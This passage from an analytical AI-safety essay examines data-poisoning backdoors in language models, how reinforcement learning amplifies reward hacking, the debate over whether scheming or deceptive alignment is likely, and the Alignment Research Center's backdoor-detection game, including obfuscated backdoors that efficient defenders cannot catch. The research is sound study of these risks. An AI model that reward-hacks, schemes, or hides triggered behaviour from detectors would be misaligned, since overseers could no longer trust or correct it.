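With 250 examples worth 20 nats each, a backdoor with a penalty K of 100 nats would last 3.9τ, and one with a penalty of 2,500 nats would last 0.7τ. This 25-fold difference in K changes the lifetime less than sixfold, and a modest change in the learning rate could change τ by more than that.

To find out why a backdoor fades, one could train several copies of the same backdoored model in different ways. One copy would train on text it generates as training proceeds, without the trigger. A model already predicts its own text as well as possible, so the average gradient is zero and only noise moves the weights. If this copy lost the backdoor as quickly as a copy trained on ordinary text, the likely cause would be drift. If it kept the backdoor, the likely cause would be interference from the ordinary text. Training both copies with and without weight decay would show how much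 weight decay contributes, and another copy could train on prompts that contain the trigger but are followed by normal answers.

To connect drift to volume, experimenters would also need to compare short and long triggers with the same payload and initial strength. If the prior matters, the backdoor with the longer trigger should fade sooner under noise alone. They would also need to count how many poisoned examples it takes to restore each lost backdoor, since a model that relearns it from two or three has probably not lost much.

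## What does this say about behaviors nobody planted?

Training can favor a narrow behavior that nobody intended. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. If the scoring has a flaw, such as tests that a program can pass without doing its job, training will reward the model for exploiting it. Researchers call this exploitation reward hacking.

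The backdoor results suggest that a small prior volume will not stop a model from learning a loophole that training rewards. Any particular backdoor has a small prior volume, yet a few hundred examples are enough to install one.

The claim about small prior volume is the least certain part. If K is only a few nats for a typical backdoor, a much less probable loophole could still be hard to learn.

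A much stronger claim is that models will become deceptive without anyone showing them how. This claim needs separate treatment because exploiting a loophole earns more reward than honest work, while a deceptive model behaves in training just as a sincere one would, so it earns the same reward.

### Showing a behavior and rewarding it

A poisoned example contains the payload, so the model never has to come up with it. Reinforcement learning, however, can strengthen only what the model does in its own attempts, so a reward for using a loophole has no effect, however large, if the model never tries the loophole.

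Suppose a model tries a certain loophole once in a million attempts. The chance that it does so at least once in 100,000 attempts is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%.

An even chance of a single occurrence takes about 693,000 attempts. If the rate never changed, 250 occurrences would take about 250 million.

Each rewarded use of the loophole makes the next one more likely, so the rate rises during training. As a toy model, let p be the probability of using the loophole, and suppose that training directly adjusts its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Training on an example of the behavior raises the log-odds by η(1 − p), where η is the step size. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for the loophole and 0 for anything else, the average increase per attempt is only ηp(1 − p), because the model gets a reward only when it uses the loophole.

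With η at 1, raising p from one in a thousand to one half takes about 8 demonstrations or about 1,000 attempts. Starting from one in a million, it takes about 15 demonstrations or about a million attempts. The number of demonstrations grows with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the starting probability, while the number of attempts grows with 1/p. A behavior with a starting probability of e^-100 might need only about a hundred demonstrations in this model, but no feasible amount of trial and error would find it.

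Real training can do better than this. Many methods score each attempt relative to other attempts at the same task. This gives a rare success extra weight, but it doesn't shorten the wait for the first one. Partial rewards can shorten that wait. A loophole that requires ten choices, each made with a one-in-four chance, has about one chance in a million overall. If each correct choice earns a little extra reward, training can strengthen the choices one at a time.

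Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, note that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty amounts to Bayesian inference, with the reward as evidence. If π₀ is the model's original behavior, the ideal result is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β),

where r(y) is the reward for output y and β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.05 and the loophole earns 1 more than honest work, the reward is worth 20 nats. That would turn odds of a million to one against the loophole into odds of about 485 to 1 in its favor. So at the ideal end point of training, a small starting probability gives little protection. It gives much more protection along the way, since training may never sample the loophole. And if an honest solution earns the same reward, the loophole has no advantage to begin with.

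### Loopholes that models already try

One in a million is an arbitrary figure and probably far too low for many loopholes. Pretraining text includes accounts of people cheating on tests and of programs that return the expected answer without computing it. If a model tries such a shortcut in 1 percent of its attempts, there is an even chance of seeing one within 69 attempts.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this using programming tasks from the company's own model training. The models learned to exploit loopholes in the tasks, then also behaved badly in unrelated situations, as in other cases of emergent misalignment. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute followed up with *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, which, as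 its title indicates, found some of the same effect outside Anthropic's training environments.

But MacDiarmid's group had first told the models about the loopholes, either in documents added to their training text or in the prompt. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can amplify the use of a loophole the model already knows about, and is weaker evidence that the model would have found it unaided. Still, a description gives less help than a poisoned example, because the model has to try the loophole before training can reward it. Ordinary training text also describes many loopholes, so the experimenters may only have sped up something that happens anyway.

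The argument from backdoors holds up fairly well for loopholes of this kind. The model's starting probability of exploiting them is high enough for training to find the behavior, and the reward then reinforces it. The argument is much less convincing for a loophole that the model is very unlikely to try at the start.

### From loopholes to deception

Deceptive alignment is the possibility that an AI system works out what its training rewards and performs well for that reason, while intending to act differently after training. Many researchers call this scheming.

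The Bayesian comparison shows why backdoor experiments are poor evidence about how likely this is. Poisoned examples shift the odds between the backdoored function and the clean one to exp(mG − K). A schemer that behaves perfectly in training and a sincere model earn the same reward, so G is zero. No amount of training then changes the odds between them, and the outcome depends on the prior and on the path that training takes. The poison counts show how readily evidence can overcome a prior penalty, but in this case there is no evidence to overcome it. (If the scoring is flawed, a model that cares only about its score could do better than a sincere one, and G would be positive.)

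Evan Hubinger, who led the work on *Sleeper Agents*, thinks backdoored models are still informative. In a public discussion of the paper in January 2024, Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, described a reversed experiment to question how much the paper showed. In his example, researchers train a model to be nice only in certain situations, and later training can't remove the niceness. Turner doubted that people worried about AI would accept this as evidence that alignment, once achieved, is stable.

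Hubinger replied that such a result would change his view considerably. He agreed that his group had trained the deception in and had not found it occurring naturally. But he argued that these models were the closest available analogy to natural deception, and that safety training had often failed to remove the behavior. Anyone who expects natural deception to be easier to remove should therefore give a reason. He also stressed that the backdoors were more robust in models closer to the feared case, which were larger or had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers.

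Turner's more general objection was that gradient descent can find almost anything when researchers train for it. For example, it can find networks that fit their training data and fail on everything else, but it almost never does so unless researchers train for that. Another participant replied that ease of learning is still some evidence, because a behavior that takes only a tiny amount of fine-tuning to produce is probably a natural extension of what the model already does.

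That reply is reasonable but weak. The tightest upper limit on K from the poison counts was about 400 nats, for the German-switching backdoor. A behavior 400 nats less probable than its absence would never appear on its own, yet about 20 examples could still install it. So the experiments are compatible with spontaneous deception being either common or practically impossible.

Nora Belrose objected that arguments for scheming predict a goal that the model pursues whenever it judges that it could succeed, not a backdoor with a single trigger. Such a goal would have thousands or millions of triggering contexts, and she expected safety training to disturb many of them. Hubinger accepted that his models didn't fully fit that description, but pointed again to the trend toward greater robustness.

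That trend is the weakest part of his case. Sören Mindermann, a co-author of the paper, cautioned that the effect of reasoning might not replicate well, because the group had shown it for only one model and one dataset, and mainly for one kind of safety training. Hubinger thought the evidence was broader. In the closest replication since then, model size and hidden reasoning both had the opposite effect.

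### Counting schemers

If training can't distinguish a schemer from a sincere model, which one it produces depends mainly on the prior. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, sets out what he calls the strict counting argument. On this argument, a sincere model needs a fairly specific goal, but a model with almost any long-term goal could have a reason to behave well in training. "More" schemers than sincere models therefore get high reward, so other things equal, training should produce a schemer.

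Belrose and Pope answered that the argument wrongly assumes every possible function is equally likely. In a parody of it, they argued that networks should always fail on new data. A network that generalizes must compute a fairly specific function, while one that only memorizes its training data can do anything on other inputs, so there are more functions of the second kind. Yet in one experiment they cite, a network learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems, even though almost none of the functions that fit those 992 get even half of the others right. They put the chance of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

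Hubinger replied that the count should be over algorithms instead of functions, and said he usually thinks of it as a count over infinite bit strings. Another commenter made the point by counting parameter settings, which is what prior volume measures. Simple functions correspond to more parameter settings, so the corrected count predicts that networks generalize. One reply below Belrose and Pope's essay argued that the counting argument and the simplicity argument are the same. If a program has n bits and a behavior fixes k of them, the other n − k can take any values, so 2^(n−k) programs show the behavior. A random program therefore shows it with probability 2^(−k).

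This keeps counting valid as a method, but it doesn't establish that schemers are more numerous, and the two sides largely agree on that. Belrose answered that "more parameter settings correspond to scheming" is a substantive empirical claim that could easily be false. Hubinger said he would be happy to count over the parameters of real networks, but that nobody understands them well enough.

Another reply cited an experiment in which a game-playing network learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin, because in training the coin was always at the right-hand end. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes corrected this. Contrasting examples therefore work well against a simple misunderstanding, but they would not work against a capable schemer, which would collect the coin wherever it was because training rewards that.

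*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) takes a position between the two camps. It argues that a count means little unless we know the sampling process, and illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, in which the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on how one draws the chord. In the comments, its author adds that very few of the possible DNA sequences for an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs readily. The author still gives counting arguments some weight, but less the further they are from how training works.

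Belrose and Pope also argue that the known biases of neural networks make scheming less likely. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behavior sharply in response to a subtle cue. Backdoors show that networks can learn such sharp changes quickly from examples, which weakens any claim that networks can't represent them. But the bias could still make sharp changes rare when the training examples contain none.

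### How much could simplicity favor a schemer?

Carlsmith considers whether schemers might be favored because their goals can be simpler. He warns against calling a hypothesis simple merely because it is probable, which would make the argument circular. He takes seriously the evidence from Mingard and others that training resembles Bayesian sampling and that random parameters favor simple functions. But he suspects that the theoretical bound behind this is nearly empty, because the more probable regions of any distribution over parameters can be described with shorter codes, so a bound of that kind would hold for every distribution. The measurements that use independent notions of complexity seem more substantial to him.

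He doubts that the advantage is large. A capable model already has concepts such as honesty and reward, so the only extra information it needs is which of them to use as its goal. If it has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about 50 bits are enough to pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, the simplest goal for a schemer would save at most about 50 parameters out of perhaps a trillion. A schemer may also need extra machinery for deciding when to stop cooperating, which would offset some or all of that saving.

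Whether 50 bits is a small amount depends on why training favors simplicity. If simple goals help only by freeing parameters for other tasks, 50 of them are negligible. On the Bayesian sampling view, though, 50 bits multiply the odds by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. That is only 35 nats, so two examples worth 20 nats each would outweigh it, but such examples can't exist if schemers and sincere models behave identically in training. Carlsmith's estimate is therefore reassuring only if the Bayesian sampling view is wrong about differences this small. (Mingard and colleagues did find that the optimizer and Bayesian sampling agree less closely when differences in volume are smaller.)

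Carlsmith also doubts that the outcome of training is independent of the path it takes. If training always selected the simplest long-term goal, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen, which had never come up in training.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

It may be possible to detect a deceptive model when it acts deceptively, even if nobody can say how likely such a model is. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, studies this in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. In its formal analogy, the sincere model corresponds to the clean function, the deceptive model to the backdoored function, and the trigger to any input showing that the model is no longer in training.

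Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define a game with these steps:

1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and a clean function f, which answers 0 or 1, from a given class of functions.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
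4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and must say which.

The defender may inspect the function it receives, and only has to decide whether a particular input triggers a backdoor, not whether the model has one. The attacker can't choose the trigger. If it could, the defender would have no chance, because the attacker could take any two functions that disagree on a rare input and call either one clean.

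The main theorem says when a defender with unlimited computing time can win. The best guaranteed probability of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where d is the VC dimension of the class of functions and Θ hides a constant factor. So detection is reliable only if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The defender labels about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the function it received and trains a new function on them. This sample has at most a one in five chance of including an input on which f and f* disagree, so the new function has usually learned from clean labels alone. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote of the new functions on the input in question. If the vote disagrees with the received function, the defender reports a backdoor. With enough votes, the defender's chance of losing is at most about 15dε, or 1.5 percent if dε is 0.001. If d were about 13 billion, the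 number of parameters in the largest model of Souly and colleagues, keeping dε at 0.001 would require f and f* to disagree on no more than one input in 13 trillion.

The condition is easier to meet than it looks. The Alignment Research Center argues that if the two functions disagreed on much more than a 1/d fraction of inputs, ordinary training on about as many examples as the model has parameters would include some of those inputs and remove the bad behavior. Any deception that survives training should therefore be rare enough to meet the condition, and so be detectable, at least in principle.

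Christiano and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for a defender that uses a prior directly. This defender draws a function h with probability proportional to

P(h) · e^(−m|h − f′|),

where f′ is the function it received, |h − f′| is the share of inputs on which h and f′ disagree, and m sets how closely h must match. It reports a backdoor if h and f′ disagree on the given input. Because f and f* are so similar, the probability of drawing any particular h changes by at most a factor of e^(2mε) between them. With mε at 0.1, that is 22 percent. The trigger therefore has little influence on which function the defender draws.

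An attacker can win if the defender has limited computing time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Christiano and colleagues construct functions that differ on a single input, where no efficient defender can detect the difference noticeably better than chance. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise, but trained networks are hard enough to understand that something similar could happen less formally. The construction depends on a secret key, and a defender who had it could easily win. In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton suggests that researchers could get a similar advantage by watching the training data and the model during training to see when a backdoor goes in.

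The game doesn't model how likely training is to produce f* in the first place, and its authors also point out limits to using it as a guide to detecting deception. The game picks the trigger at random, but a deceptive model's trigger depends on the model's reasoning about whether it is in training. The defender's strategies work by finding a more typical function near the suspicious one. If ordinary training favored deception, retraining could produce another deceptive model, and so could sampling from a prior that favored deception.

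They are more hopeful about defenses that look at how a model computes its answer. Their example is a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and gives an answer at the end of a branch. If inputs are uniformly random and the tree isn't too large, the defender only has to count the tests applied to an input, because a rare exception needs a long branch, which ordinary inputs rarely reach. This requires no retraining, but nobody has yet found a comparable check for neural networks.
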